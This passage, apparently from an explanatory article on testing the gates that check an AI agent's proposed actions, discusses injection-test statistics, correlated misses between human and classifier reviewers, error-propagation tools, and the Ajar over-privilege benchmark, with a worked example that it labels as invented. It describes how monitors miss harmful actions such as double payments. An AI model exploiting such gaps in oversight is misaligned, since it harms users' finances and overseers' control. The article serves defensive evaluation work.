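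Anthropic's result of no successful injections in 720 attempts has the same problem. The upper limit on the injection success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. Because they covered only 72 distinct scenarios, the limit is 4.1%, and it applies only to attacks like those tested.

An attack success rate of zero also means little if the attack fails without the gate. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not report attack success rates for the defences it tested, because the benchmark's standard attack already failed against the undefended agent.

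### Combining gates

When two gates check the same proposals, people often multiply their miss rates. Anthropic's tester study shows how far off this can be. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (86.4%), and auto mode allowed 116 (11.0%). If their misses were independent, both would miss

86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%

of the commands, or about 100. They actually both missed 110, or 10.4%.

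Multiplying the two miss rates greatly overstates what the person adds, even though the difference looks small. If the errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught only six. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. Adding a person to the classifier lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, whereas adding the classifier to a person lowered it from 86.4% to 10.4%.

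Multiplying does work if the second rate covers only the proposals that the first gate missed:

116/1,053 × 110/116 = 10.4%

To get that second rate, testers need both gates' decisions on every fault.

#### Gates that share an input

The error can be much larger when gates read the same false information. Suppose that three gates each miss 10% of harmful proposals. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%. But suppose that a share s of harmful proposals rests on a false supplier record that every gate reads, and that every gate passes these. If each gate independently misses a share q of the rest, k gates together miss

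s + (1 − s)·q^k

If s is 5% and q is 5.3%, one gate alone misses 10%, two together miss 5.3%, and three miss 5.0%. Adding more gates can't bring the miss rate below 5% if they all read that record.

Experiments also suggest that errors do more damage when all the agents share them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into multi-agent systems that answer questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in an input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

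In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a system with a second path for evidence succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with about 3% for systems without one. The second path carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault, so it was bound to help when the fault hit the other copy. Recovery failed when a fault reached every path.

### Tools for finding weak handoffs

Testing every fault at every handoff takes many runs. Two recent methods try to estimate where errors spread, which could help testers decide where to start.

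#### REPA

Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, predicts how strongly an error inserted at one point will change the system's final output. It runs the system on each question with and without the error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. REPA uses about 100 of these comparisons to estimate how much of a change each agent passes on, then combines the estimates along the chain.

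For example, if the researcher passes on 90% of a change, the planner 80% and the executor all of it, 72% reaches the end. The full method uses tables of numbers instead of single percentages because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can lead to another.

The main test ranked the test conditions by how much errors changed the output, and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly. REPA averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between.

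REPA was less impressive at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. In a separate test with one agent disabled, REPA identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, while choosing the agent whose output had changed most was correct 43% of the time.

All of these tests used question-answering tasks, and REPA predicts changes in content, not the chance of failure. One wrong digit in an account number is a small change to a message, but it could send a payment to the wrong place.

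#### IE-Prop

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, present IE-Prop, which reads the log of a finished run and estimates the chance that each agent's answer is wrong. For each message, it learns one effect on the receiver's risk if the sender was right (δ₀) and another if the sender was wrong (δ₁). For a receiver with one sender, the estimated risk is

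r = σ(b + (1 − r_s)·δ₀ + r_s·δ₁)

Here b comes from signs of uncertainty in the receiver's own output, r_s is the sender's estimated risk, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose b is −1, δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 2. The receiver's risk is then 27% when the sender's is 20%, and rises to 50% when the sender's is 60%. A negative δ₁ would mean that the receiver tends to correct the sender's mistake.

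Ganguly and colleagues measured how often a method rates a wrong answer as riskier than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher than a method that read only the receiver's output. In sequential chains, however, it averaged 0.655 and scored close to 0.5 on medical questions with the smallest model.

The tests covered three question-answering benchmarks and small Qwen models. IE-Prop needs the finished log, so it can't stop a payment, but it could help a reviewer choose which logs to read first.

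### Permission that nobody has tried to use

Attack tests cover only the actions that an agent proposes. If the planner never proposes a transfer to Harbour Paint, the test won't show whether the gate would approve one. Sharma and colleagues' tool, Ajar, queries the gate about such actions directly.

Ajar starts with a task whose correct steps are known. It replays those steps and, at each point, offers the gate actions that the task doesn't need, such as the right tool with the wrong account. Each gets a weight for harm, from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The main score, over-privilege leakage, is

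total weight of unneeded actions allowed / total weight of unneeded actions offered

A gate that refuses every action has no leakage, so Ajar also measures the share of required actions that the gate allows. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, and separately measured how many ordinary tasks failed because of each defence.

| Defence | Leakage | Required actions allowed | Change in tasks completed |
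|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant (a model predicts what the user would permit) | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL (software tracks where values came from) | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent (rules for each task, updated as it runs) | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A (fixed permissions for each task) | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |

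A list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments leaked 35.5%. Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, but Progent completed 37 percentage points more tasks, so leakage and task completion need to be measured separately.

The order of the first four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. Sharma and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole tasks, since one bad policy can cause the same error in every test of a task. Auto mode clearly leaked more, but it was designed to stop dangerous actions, not every unneeded one. Its score also covers only the actions that its agent agreed to propose. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules about what a task needs.

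For Harbour Print, the same approach would mean testing the gate with a transfer to Harbour Paint, a second transfer for the same invoice, and a change to the supplier record, even if no planner has ever proposed them.

### An invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. The firm has run 80 different tasks, each with one fault. A second model reviews each proposal, then fixed rules check it just before it reaches the simulated bank. Both checks record a decision on every harmful proposal.

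| Fault (invented results) | Tasks | Harmful proposals | Model approved | Rules allowed | Actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped limit | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped account | 20 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| False finding | 20 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Unauthorised instruction | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 72 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

The firm also ran 100 different harmless tasks. The system completed 96 without the gates and 88 with them. The model wrongly blocked six of the eight tasks that the system completed only without the gates, and the rules blocked the other two.

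The unsafe action rate is 5 in 80, or 6.3%. The testers chose the mix of faults, so this isn't a forecast of how many real payments will go wrong. For a reviewer, it matters more that all five unsafe actions were second payments of invoices the firm had already paid by card. Both gates missed them because they read the same accounts, where nobody had entered the card payments. Multiplying the gates' miss rates would have predicted about three joint misses instead of five.

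The model approved 45 of the 72 harmful proposals and stopped nothing that the rules allowed, so the result depends almost entirely on the rules. The model also caused most of the false blocks. That is a reason to give it better evidence or remove it, but first someone who hasn't read the rules should write a new set of faults, because the model might catch problems that the people who wrote the rules didn't think of.

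The zeros also need careful interpretation. In the last row, the planner ignored the unauthorised instruction in eight tasks, so only 12 harmful proposals reached the gates. Zero misses in 12 proposals is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22%. If the rules refuse every change to bank details without separate confirmation, reading the code will give the reviewer more assurance than those 12 tests.

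The reviewer shouldn't let this system pay invoices unattended yet. The firm could enter card payments on the day they happen, or have the bookkeeper confirm that each invoice is unpaid. The firm should then test the fix on new tasks, because passing the old 20 would show only that it had fixed those cases. Even if 60 new false-finding tasks produced no double payments, the true rate of double payments on such tasks could still be as high as about 5%.
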